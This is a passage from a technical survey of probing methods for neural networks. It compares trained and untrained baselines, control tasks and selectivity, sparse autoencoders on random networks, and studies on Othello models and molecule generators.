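Zhang and Bowman's networks had one vector for each of 50,000 words. Transformers such as BERT split rarer words into pieces, so a probe on an untrained network can also use those pieces. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 probing tasks in 42 languages from 10 language families. Each example has a sentence, one word in it and a grammatical label for that word, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues probed multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two transformers pretrained on about 100 languages each. Both did better than a recurrent network that had no pretraining and read the sentences letter by letter.

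Extending Zhang and Bowman's work, Acs and colleagues also concluded that untrained transformers may memorize word identities and the configurations in which they occur in the training data. Their tasks are harder than most to solve by pure memorization because they include rare and ambiguous words. For example, "read" can be present or past tense, so a probe that only looks up the word has to give the same answer for both. But a probe can also resolve some ambiguous cases by memorizing context. An untrained network passes on a trace of a context word such as "yesterday", and with enough examples a probe could learn that this word goes with the past tense.

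Splitting words into pieces complicates the expectation that a probe on an untrained network performs at chance on new words. Multilingual BERT splits the average word in this dataset into 1.9 pieces, but the average word under test into 3.1, because grammatical endings make words longer. If "-ed" is a separate piece, it has the same random vector in every verb, so a probe that has linked this vector to the past tense can label a verb it has never seen. Probes on an untrained transformer should therefore score well above chance on new words where pieces match grammatical endings, and lower where the tokenizer splits words elsewhere. The explanation that these probes rely on word identity still holds if it is applied to pieces instead of whole words.

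Testing a probe on unseen words isolates learned similarity between words only if those words share no informative word pieces with the training set. Otherwise, a probe on an untrained network can score high because of shared spelling.

### Othello, and what a change of labels does to the gap

Board games allow a cleaner test because the rules determine the right answer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT on lists of Othello moves that named only the squares where players had placed discs. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

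They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A move in Othello flips the opponent's discs that it encloses, so the colour of a square can change many times in a game and depends on the whole sequence of moves. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. Linear probes on the untrained network were wrong 26.7 percent of the time after the first layer and 28.9 percent after the eighth. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4 percent of the time on the model trained with random games and 23.6 percent on a model trained with about 110,000 championship games.

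Discs never leave the board, so whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves. By a rough calculation, a probe that identified occupied squares perfectly but guessed their colour at random would be right on all empty squares and on half of the occupied 47 percent, for an error of about 23.5 percent. The untrained network's error was within a few percentage points of this, as expected if its states contain a blurred list of the moves so far. The error for the model trained on championship games matched the 23.5 percent estimate almost exactly, so its linear probe may have detected little more than which squares were occupied.

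A probe with one hidden layer was still wrong about 25 percent of the time on the untrained network, but its error fell to 1.7 percent in the seventh layer of the model trained on random games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the state of the board but stored it in a nonlinear form. They also edited hidden states to change the probe's output for a square, and the edits affected which moves the model predicted.

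In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the need for a nonlinear probe came from the labels. They trained a linear probe to classify whether an Othello disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The 99 percent linear score in the survey by Lee and colleagues is for probes trained on these labels.

Suppose the network stores the owner of the disc on a square along one direction, with +1 for the player to move and −1 for the opponent. A black disc then has the value +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. White discs also take both values, so no weight on this direction separates the two colors. To recover the color, a probe would have to flip the sign depending on whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

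The trained network's lead under a linear probe grew from about 6 points to a much larger margin between these studies, although neither network changed in a way that matters here. The new labels should barely raise an untrained network's score, because a linear probe can recover hardly any information about a disc's colour or owner from its states. A small gap between trained and untrained scores may therefore mean that training added little, or that the researcher chose labels that don't match how the trained network represents the information.

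### A molecule generator

The most extreme result to date comes from SynFlowNet, a model that assembles molecules from purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. It is a GFlowNet, a type of generative model that builds an object step by step. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied a version trained with a standard drug-likeness score as its reward. They fitted linear probes to the network's representations of 32,054 molecules for eleven properties, including size, polarity and drug-likeness itself.

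A S and colleagues probed a trained network for properties of molecules. The probe for molecular size reached an R² of 0.996 (the share of variation explained, at most 1), and the probe for halogen atoms made no ranking errors. With shuffled labels, the probes for yes-or-no properties fell to chance. They then repeated the test on the same molecules with an untrained copy of the network, which had random weights. The untrained network scored 0.581 for drug-likeness, compared with 0.586 for the trained one. Training improved the score most for flexibility, by 0.036, and the untrained network did marginally better on size and weight.

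The study used five probe seeds but only one random initialization. The standard deviation over probe seeds was 0.016 for drug-likeness, three times the gap, so there is no evidence that training helped on this property. A S and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single initialization and ran the untrained control only on a random split of the molecules. They also tested the trained network on a harder split, in which training and test molecules share no core structure.

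The same explanation applies to molecules. The network receives each molecule as a graph of atoms, with features that identify each atom, and averages or sums over the atoms at the end. A molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights, and it contains chlorine if any of its atoms is chlorine. A random network that passes on its input and pools it will keep such totals, much as a random transformer keeps an approximate bag of words.

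Drug-likeness is different because it combines several properties through nonlinear curves, which limits how well a linear probe can predict it. A linear probe given only standard chemical descriptors, with no neural network, scored 0.612, although drug-likeness is an exact function of such descriptors. If a linear probe can reach only about 0.6 on this property, even a network that had learned a great deal about drug-likeness might show no advantage unless it represented the score itself linearly. Training on a reward for drug-likeness evidently did not produce such a representation.

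This bears on the claim about the softmax only by analogy. The policy chooses its next step through a softmax over possible actions, and this did not make the rewarded property any easier for probes to read. But the network was never trained to output a prediction of drug-likeness, and the theory for language models concerns concepts that distinguish one next token from another. A fairer test would probe for what decides the next action. A S and colleagues note that none of their probes does this, even though the trained policy produces rewarded molecules and the untrained one cannot.

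### The scores side by side

Where a study reports several layers, the table gives the score from the best layer for each network. The "without the network" column gives the score of the lookup table for the tagging tasks, of always answering "empty" for Othello, and of a linear probe on chemical descriptors for the molecules. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives R².

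| Study and property | Probe | Without the network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Bowman, parts of speech, all probe data | One hidden layer | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| The same, 1 percent of probe data | One hidden layer | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Zhang and Bowman, supertags, all probe data | One hidden layer | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| The same, 1 percent of probe data | One hidden layer | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |
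| Vargas and colleagues, sentiment of tweets | Linear | – | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues, Othello squares | Linear | 53 | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| The same | One hidden layer | 53 | 74.6 | 98.3 |
| A S and colleagues, drug-likeness | Linear | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

The sentiment result belongs with the low-data rows, since the small training set covers few of the words in the test tweets.

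The untrained scores are all consistent with the word-identity account, but the evidence for it is uneven. Zhang and Bowman tested it directly. For Othello and the molecules, the account rests on arithmetic and on the nature of the properties. The untrained network does best relative to the trained one on drug-likeness and on parts of speech with all the data. These are also the two rows where a method without a network comes close to the trained score or beats it.

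### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Training a probe requires labels for a property chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many times more than a hidden state has entries, and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept in the network. Because a dictionary can have tens of thousands of directions, they often use a language model to score them. The model writes a description from passages in which a direction is active, then uses the description to predict where else the direction will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the direction's interpretability score.

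Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on trained and randomized Pythia models. Each dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the hidden state has entries, and rebuilt each state from 32 of them. They scored 100 random directions from each dictionary. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained network and the randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while scores for the control that received noise as input stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored more clearly above the randomized versions.

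Word identity explains well why sparse autoencoders find interpretable directions in untrained networks. If a hidden state is Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero, then a random layer that multiplies the state by a matrix W produces WDz. The coefficients stay the same, and only the dictionary changes, from D to WD. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a sparse description after the layer if there was one before it. A language model always starts with one, because each initial state is the embedding of a single token, and that token still stands out after random attention. So a dictionary can have a direction for each common token. "Active on the word 'cabinet'" is an accurate description of such a direction, and a language model can easily check it.

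The noise control breaks this link by giving the same token a different vector every time. Its scores fell to near chance even though it used the trained weights. The nonlinear steps may also contribute. In small-scale experiments, Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to describe with a few directions. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of their input or add to it.

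Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each direction. Directions in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomized models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference because a direction for a single word can be as easy to describe as a direction for an abstract idea.

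Adam Karvonen and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024 with models that play chess. Their dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained model than from one with random weights. A concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once does not correspond to any one move in the input, so a dictionary of moves would not contain it.

#### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomizes parts of the autoencoder and keeps the language model fully trained, so this setup resembles a control on the probe more than an untrained baseline. The main experiments use the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 directions. In one version, the directions are random and stay fixed while the rest of the autoencoder learns. In another, the encoder, which determines when each direction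 is active, is random and fixed. In a third, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The constrained autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier had to detect a concept from a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on these measures does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. They found further support in experiments on artificial data, where three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions.

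Much of the comparison depends on the version whose directions can move, which makes it less damning than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at a right angle to that starting point. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 entries, so two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of only about 0.02. A direction that stayed "near random" by this definition may therefore have learned a great deal. With strictly fixed directions, the editing score fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance explained by one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But the concept-detection score was 0.70 with fixed random directions, level with the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

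#### Concepts that several words share

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report a much wider gap between trained and untrained networks. They use no autoencoder, but feed each vocabulary item to a model on its own and record only the sign of each entry in the hidden state. For a concept such as animals, they take a list of about 50 words and look for entries on which these words agree in sign more than the rest of the vocabulary does. An entry scores 0.75, the threshold for calling the concept detectable, if the share of positive signs among the animal words differs from the share among other words by 50 percentage points.

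All 175 concepts passed in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and none passed in versions with random weights. In Mistral 7B, 11 of the 175 passed with random weights, while 168 of the 171 that its vocabulary could express passed in the trained version. When Nalagatla and colleagues searched without word lists, they found 0, 0 and 1 group in the three random networks in 200 attempts. The words in that group, among them "widely", "itched" and "installed", had nothing obvious in common.

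Chance alone roughly predicts the scores of the random Qwen and Gemma networks. In an untrained model, the signs for 50 animal names are like 50 coin tosses. The share of heads has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the best of the 2,560 entries in Qwen's hidden state should be off by about 25 points, for a score of roughly 0.62. The random Qwen averaged 0.61 and the random Gemma 0.60. Mistral's 0.68 needs another explanation. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that similarities in the input embeddings might show through more strongly because Mistral has a smaller vocabulary. But if the embeddings are random too, there are no such similarities. Another possibility is that Mistral's word lists were shorter, since a small vocabulary has fewer animal names that are single tokens, and the signs in a shorter list are more likely to match by chance. The study used one random seed for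 each model, so its results can't distinguish these explanations from luck.

This result is compatible with that of Heap and colleagues because the two methods measure different things. Heap and colleagues' judge gives a high score to a direction that is active only on "cabinet", and a random network has such a direction for every common token. Nalagatla and colleagues look for something that "cat", "horse" and "sparrow" have in common, which independent random vectors would share only by chance.

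Shared structure of this kind is also more like a linear direction, which has to hold across many word pairs. Untrained networks lack this structure, so training must produce it where it exists. The evidence so far covers only single words without context.

A S and colleagues also fitted a sparse autoencoder to their trained molecule model and found separate directions for fluorine, chlorine, bromine, iodine and boron. They did not repeat this on the untrained network, and doing so would be a good further test. If the input-identity explanation is right, the same directions should appear there, because each atom's identity is part of the input.

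## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well on an untrained network by learning which label goes with which word. It can do the same on a trained network, whose hidden states also identify the words, so comparing the two networks does not show how much of the trained network's score comes from this lookup. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how well a probe can learn such word-label pairs.

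*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post, illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A representation assigns each word one of two symbols, and R and S share a symbol, so the representation does not distinguish them. But real hidden states also contain the identity of the word. A probe can then memorize from its training labels which words are R and which are S, and score as if the representation separated the two.

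### Building a control task

A control task starts from a real one, such as tagging each word in a corpus with one of 45 parts of speech. For every word type v, the researcher draws a label C(v) at random from the same 45 tags, with the probabilities that the tags have in real text. Every occurrence of v then has the label C(v), whatever the sentence. The researcher trains a probe of the same design on the same hidden states with these labels and computes

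selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Take the sentences "The dogs run fast" and "The fast run ended". One possible draw gives these labels:

| Word type | Real tag, first sentence | Real tag, second sentence | Control label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | noun |
| dogs | noun | – | preposition |
| run | verb | noun | determiner |
| fast | adverb | adjective | noun |
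| ended | – | verb | adjective |

A control task assigns each word a label at random. "Run" keeps the same label whether it is a verb or a noun. No network can have learned these labels in advance, because they are random, so a probe that beats chance on them must have read the word's identity from the hidden state and memorized its label.

Drawing control labels from the real tag frequencies gives both tasks a similar chance level, so differences in guessing accuracy don't affect the subtraction. Hewitt and Liang say the exact distribution isn't crucial. They contrast their design with 2017 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who trained networks on labels drawn separately for every example to test whether a network can fit pure noise.

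Some tasks need a different kind of random label. In dependency parsing, each word attaches to another word called its head. In "The dogs run fast", "the" attaches to "dogs", and "dogs" and "fast" attach to "run". Hewitt and Liang's second task is to predict the position of each word's head. Assigning each word type a random position would not work as a control, since that position may not exist in a short sentence. They instead randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. If "dogs" is assigned the last-word rule, its control head in this sentence is "fast".

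### The ceiling on a control score

A probe can only guess the control label of a word that was not in its training set. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occurred in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If a probe trains on "The dogs run fast" and the test sentence is "The fast run ended", three of the four test words appeared in training. If the best guess for an unseen word is right 14 percent of the time, the highest expected accuracy is 75 percent plus 14 percent of the remaining 25, or 78.5 percent.

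The ceiling is much higher in a real corpus, because common words make up most of the text. The probe that memorized best in Hewitt and Liang's experiments reached 94.1 percent on the part-of-speech control task, so the ceiling on their data can hardly be lower than that. None of their probes scored above 97.5 percent on real part-of-speech tagging. A probe that memorizes nearly everything it can will therefore have a selectivity of about 3 percentage points on this task, even if the network represents grammar very well.

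### Linear and nonlinear probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo, a language model that builds a vector for each word from its letters and passes it through two bidirectional LSTM layers. They probed the first layer, which earlier work had found the most useful for grammar, and trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. They compared a linear probe with neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the dependency task, they used a bilinear probe instead of the linear one. It scores word j as a possible head of word i by h_j·(A h_i) + b, where A is a trained matrix.

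| Probe | Part of speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependency heads: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of the paper gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe's selectivity, which is the tabulated value for the same probe with dropout.)

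Adding a hidden layer improved part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points. The gain on the real task is tiny beside the extra capacity to memorize, so it is weak evidence that a nonlinear probe finds more grammar in ELMo. The dependency results are less clear-cut, because the nonlinear probes gained 3 to 5 points on the real task and about 10 on the control. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntax is not available to a bilinear probe, and that a researcher might sometimes prefer a nonlinear probe despite its low selectivity. Other researchers reject limits on the probe's complexity and measure description length instead.

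The linear probe can also memorize labels for individual words, since it learned arbitrary labels for most of the words in running text. High linear decodability in a trained network therefore does not by itself show that the network arranged its states by grammar.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes made by ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The nonlinear probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular proper names ending in "s", such as the company "Dataproducts", as plural proper nouns. Based on manual inspection, Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detects signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately, then combines them into a distinction that the network itself does not make. If they are right, these errors show a less selective probe giving a less faithful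 picture of the network.

### Restricting the probe

Researchers usually restrict a probe to close the gap between its training and test accuracy. This does not stop the probe from memorizing word labels, because those labels are still correct on the test set. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested how several restrictions affect selectivity. The table gives accuracy on the real task, then selectivity. Hewitt and Liang chose the settings in the last column by hand, using selectivity as a guide.

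| Probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Chosen with control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2, 26.0 | 97.1, 29.8 | 97.0, 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3, 4.5 | 97.5, 4.1 | 97.2, 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3, 4.2 | 97.4, 3.4 | 97.2, 15.4 |
| Dependency heads, bilinear | 89.0, 6.6 | 90.4, 16.7 | 91.0, 7.9 |
| Dependency heads, one hidden layer | 92.3, −0.7 | 93.8, 0.7 | 90.5, 6.2 |
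| Dependency heads, two hidden layers | 93.9, 1.9 | 94.7, 1.3 | 92.8, 3.0 |

For part of speech, the best restriction was a smaller probe. A linear probe that maps 1,024-entry states to 45 tags has about 46,000 weights. Limiting its matrix to rank 10 reduces this to about 10,700, because the probe first compresses each state to ten numbers and then assigns a tag from them. Accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.2 points, so ten directions are nearly enough for 45 tags. Control accuracy fell from 71.2 to 64.0 percent, and presumably stayed that high because a probe that gets the most common words right is already right on much of the text.

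Dropout, which sets a random share of the probe's inputs to zero at each training step, was the most popular restriction at the time. It lowered the selectivity of both nonlinear part-of-speech probes, plausibly because a word's identity is spread over many entries of the hidden state, so the remaining entries still identify the word. The bilinear probe was an exception, with a selectivity of 16.7 under dropout. That is more than twice the selectivity of the setting Hewitt and Liang chose, which had slightly higher accuracy.

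Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could improve selectivity with little loss of accuracy, especially on dependency heads. But it worked only at certain penalty strengths, and Hewitt and Liang found no simple rule for choosing one. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech probes, though it made the nonlinear dependency probes more selective.

Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. On part of speech, smaller sets raised selectivity while accuracy stayed high, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorize random ones. On dependency heads, accuracy on the real task fell substantially. Some of the rise in part-of-speech selectivity would occur even if the probe memorized every word in its training set, because 400 sentences contain far fewer word types, which lowers the maximum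 control score. Selectivity scores from training sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### An untrained layer and a control task together

The most informative experiment in the paper combines the control task with Proj0, the untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The next table gives the scores of linear probes for part of speech and bilinear probes for dependency heads, both with default settings. The control scores are linguistic-task accuracy minus selectivity.

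| Hidden states | Part of speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependency heads: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

A researcher who used only the untrained baseline would see that ELMo's second layer beats Proj0 by 0.3 points on part-of-speech tagging and might conclude that training added no part-of-speech information to this layer. With a nonlinear probe, the second layer scores slightly lower than Proj0 (97.0 percent against 97.1).

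Selectivity alone would also be misleading evidence that a model's states represent parts of speech. Proj0 has a selectivity of 20.6 even though its contextual layer is untrained. The selectivity probably comes from the trained word vectors underneath, which place similar words close together and so make real tags easier to learn than random ones.

The two checks show that the second layer matches Proj0's accuracy although word identity is harder to read from it. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on this layer rely far less on word identity and must therefore use properties that emerged in training. Zhang and Bowman's experiment also supports this conclusion, because their trained network outperformed the untrained one by 15 points when the probe had only 1 percent of its data.

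The inference is weaker than the difference in selectivity suggests. The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher, but 10.5 of these points come from the lower control score and only 0.3 from the real task. Training made it harder for a probe to look up words, and that alone raises selectivity. To conclude that training also made grammar easier to read, one has to assume that a probe on the second layer could not have reached 96.6 percent by lookup, even though it can still learn an arbitrary label for most tokens there. The blog post is similarly cautious about ELMo's two trained layers. It treats the selectivity scores as consistent with the idea that probes on the first layer are more accurate because they use word identity, but not as confirmation.

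On dependency heads, the untrained baseline is more informative than the control task. The untrained baseline, Proj0, trails the trained layers by 5 and 10 points in accuracy, and its selectivity is negative. The two trained layers have almost the same selectivity, although their accuracies differ by 5 points. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer was more selective with every probe, but the bilinear scores in their table are a small exception.

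These results are also some evidence against the softmax being the main cause of linear decodability. ELMo predicts words with a softmax applied to the second layer, so if it were the main cause, one would expect probes to score higher on that layer. Linear and bilinear probes instead score higher on the first layer for both tasks. The comparison is not decisive, because the first layer is also closer to the word vectors, which helps with any label that depends partly on the word.

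### Low selectivity when the concept is present

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so it can fall because the control score rises. Suppose two networks represent a concept equally well, and a probe reads it from both with 99 percent accuracy. In one network, word identity is also easy to read, and the control score is 96 percent. In the other, later layers have made word identity harder to read, and the control score is 60 percent. Selectivity is 3 percentage points in the first network and 39 in the second.

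The problem is worst for concepts that depend only on the word. Whether "sparrow" names an animal is fixed for the word type, like a control label. If the test words also occur in the training set, a probe can memorize both kinds of label and score almost perfectly on both tasks. Selectivity is then close to zero, even if the network has a direction that clearly separates animals from other words. Testing on words that are not in the training set avoids this. Accuracy on the control task then falls to chance, while accuracy on the real task stays high if similar words have similar hidden states.

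Selectivity can be negative throughout a model's training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* probed two Pythia models, with about 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. Two of its twelve tasks had negative selectivity at every checkpoint in both models. One was to predict how far away a word's head is and on which side, in nine classes. The other was to predict how many steps the word is from the root of the sentence's dependency tree, in twelve classes.

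Both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word. "Dogs" may attach to the next word in one sentence and to a word five places away in another. Its control label never changes, and a linear probe can easily identify the word from the residual stream, so the control task is easier than the real one. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily over training, so training made them easier for a probe to read.

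In the Pythia models, the control scores changed very little during training, and for many tasks the selectivity curve was almost the real-score curve shifted down. The Pythia study dates a concept's emergence by the steepest rise in selectivity, which a constant shift does not affect. Subtracting a control therefore matters less for comparing checkpoints of one model than for comparing ELMo's layers, as Hewitt and Liang do, because the control scores differ by several points between those layers. Concept Energy, the Pythia study's gradient-based measure, subtracts a control for the same reason that selectivity does. According to the study, its timing results for the two tasks with negative selectivity should be interpreted with caution.

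### What counts as a type

Hewitt and Liang assign random labels to words, but a researcher can assign them to any unit that recurs, and this choice changes the result. In five of the Pythia tasks, the probe predicts a statistic of the text, such as the log-probability of a token given the previous token. The control for this task assigns a random number to each pair of tokens, and controls for longer contexts use triples. All occurrences of a pair or triple go in either the training set or the test set, so the control probe is tested on random numbers for units it has never seen.

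The control probe did worse than predicting the average, so its R² was negative. Subtracting it gave a selectivity higher than the real score, and on some tasks selectivity exceeded 1, the highest possible R². This control does not measure memorization, because the split already makes memorizing pairs useless. It also fails to detect memorized facts about single tokens. For example, a probe could learn that "cabinet" is improbable after most words and use this for new pairs that end in "cabinet".

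The study's other scores suggest that information about single tokens accounts for part of the probe's performance. At the end of training, the best layer of the larger model reached an R² of 0.82 for the log-probability of a token given the previous one. When the target excluded the token's own log-probability, leaving only the effect of the previous token, the best score was 0.63. A control task that assigns one random number to each token, tested on new pairs of tokens the probe has already seen, would measure how much of the 0.82 a probe could reach by memorizing token values.

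At the other extreme, the unit can be the whole prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them, and adding it to a hidden state can make a model perform the task. Nadaf tested whether probes with one hidden layer of 1,024 units could read the answer from the hidden states of prompts without examples, on twelve tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's ten best guesses.

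The control kept the same hidden states but shuffled the answers among the inputs. On a task that asks for the colour of an object, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 across the six models, and the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are few colour words, so a probe that ignores the input and names the ten most common colours is nearly always right. The real probes' high scores are therefore not strong evidence that the answer is readable. Nadaf counted an answer as readable only if selectivity was at least 0.05, and this rule removed all six false positives.

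Nadaf calls this a Hewitt and Liang control, but it measures how well a probe can do by guessing common answers, not how well it can memorize. He put each input in either the training set or the test set, so the control probe could not carry memorized answers over to the test set. The control was the right check for the colour task.

The small number of test inputs also makes selectivities close to 0.05 unreliable. The colour task has 85 objects, so the held-out fifth has about 17, and one object changes the score by about 0.06. Nadaf counts capital cities in an instruction-tuned Mistral model as readable, but the probe scored 0.118 there, or about two of 18 held-out countries. The best result, for the first letter of a word in an instruction-tuned Gemma model, is much more reliable, since the real probe scored 0.91 and the control 0.35.

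### Labels that belong to a sentence

If the label describes a whole sentence, such as its sentiment, a control task that uses the sentence as its unit doesn't work. Each sentence normally occurs only once, so every example gets its own random label, and any probe's held-out accuracy is at chance. The control task instead needs a smaller unit that occurs in both the training and test sets.

For subject-verb agreement, the Pythia study assigns random labels according to the last word before the verb. It uses 29,985 sentences in which one to four nouns between the subject and the verb differ in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The last word needs attention because a lookup table that predicts the verb's number from that word alone is right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for always guessing the more common number.

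How the sentences were selected probably explains this. If the word before the verb is a noun, it is often an intervening noun, whose number is the opposite of the subject's. The table can then learn that "cabinet" goes with a plural verb without any information about the subject. The probe reached about 93 percent after roughly 1,000 training steps, so it did find more information than the last word contains.

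A random-label control cannot detect this shortcut because it measures how easily a probe can attach arbitrary labels to last words. The lookup table detects it by measuring how well the last word predicts the real label. A probe could have high selectivity and still get most of its accuracy from the shortcut. Sentence-level probing therefore needs both a control task and a text-only baseline.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used several controls of this kind in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They probed five language models for the factors that people consider when they assign blame, such as whether a person in a story acted deliberately or had a duty to prevent the harm. In one story, a general orders a strike on one of two buildings without knowing that workers are inside. They wrote some of the stories from templates for eight types of scenario and adapted the others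 from Reddit posts. Template stories of the same type share much of their background, so Yu and colleagues trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth to prevent it from succeeding by recognizing a familiar scenario. They split the Reddit stories at random.

Probes for intention and duty approached 90 percent balanced accuracy in the three larger models, compared with 50 percent for chance. With shuffled labels, the probes stayed near chance. Yu and colleagues also fitted probes to a random projection, which uses a fixed random matrix to reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers. Probes on the full states generally did better.

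A third control used no language model, only each story's TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted down for words that many stories share. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B beat this control at most layers. Yu and colleagues do not report the same for the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the scores for those models may reflect little more than the stories' word choice.

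### Choosing a control

The right control depends on what else could have produced the probe's score. If a researcher picks the best of 24 layers by test score, luck alone will lift the result above chance, and running the same procedure on shuffled labels shows by how much. To measure how well a probe can fit labels simply because its input has many dimensions, a researcher can replace the hidden states with independent Gaussian vectors and check the probe's score on the training set.

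A random projection leaves the probe with few weights but roughly preserves the distances between states. If a probe still scores well on 64 random combinations of the coordinates, its success on the full states does not depend on having thousands of weights. If the score drops sharply, the property depends on detail that the projection loses.

None of the five controls in the table measures what the architecture contributes, for which a researcher also needs an untrained network.

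| Control | What the researcher does | Confound it removes | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels among the examples at random and repeats the whole procedure | Luck in choosing layers or settings | Words that predict the label, and memorized word labels |
| Gaussian features | Replaces each hidden state with an independent random vector of the same size | Uneven label frequencies, and on the training set the fit that many dimensions allow | Anything in the text |
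| Random projection | Compresses each hidden state with a fixed random matrix before fitting | The large number of weights in the probe | Strong word cues, which survive the compression |
| Text-only features | Fits a classifier to word counts, TF-IDF features or a lookup table | Words that predict the real label | Context that even an untrained network passes on |
| Control task | Gives each word type, or another recurring unit, a fixed random label | Memorized labels for that unit | Shortcuts through other units, and trained word vectors under untrained layers |

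## Information held and information easy to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that it is a mistake to treat a gap in probe scores as a gap in information, as the comparisons so far do. In Claude Shannon's sense of "information", a hidden state cannot hold more about a label than the sentence does, and the states of nearly every network, trained or untrained, hold exactly as much.

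### The data-processing argument

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all subjects are singular, the label T has an entropy H(T) of 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and a hidden state R is the uncertainty that the state removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains for an observer who knows the state R and can compute anything from it. Processing the state first cannot help such an observer, so I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R) for every function f, which is the data-processing inequality. A frozen network computes R from the sentence S alone, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

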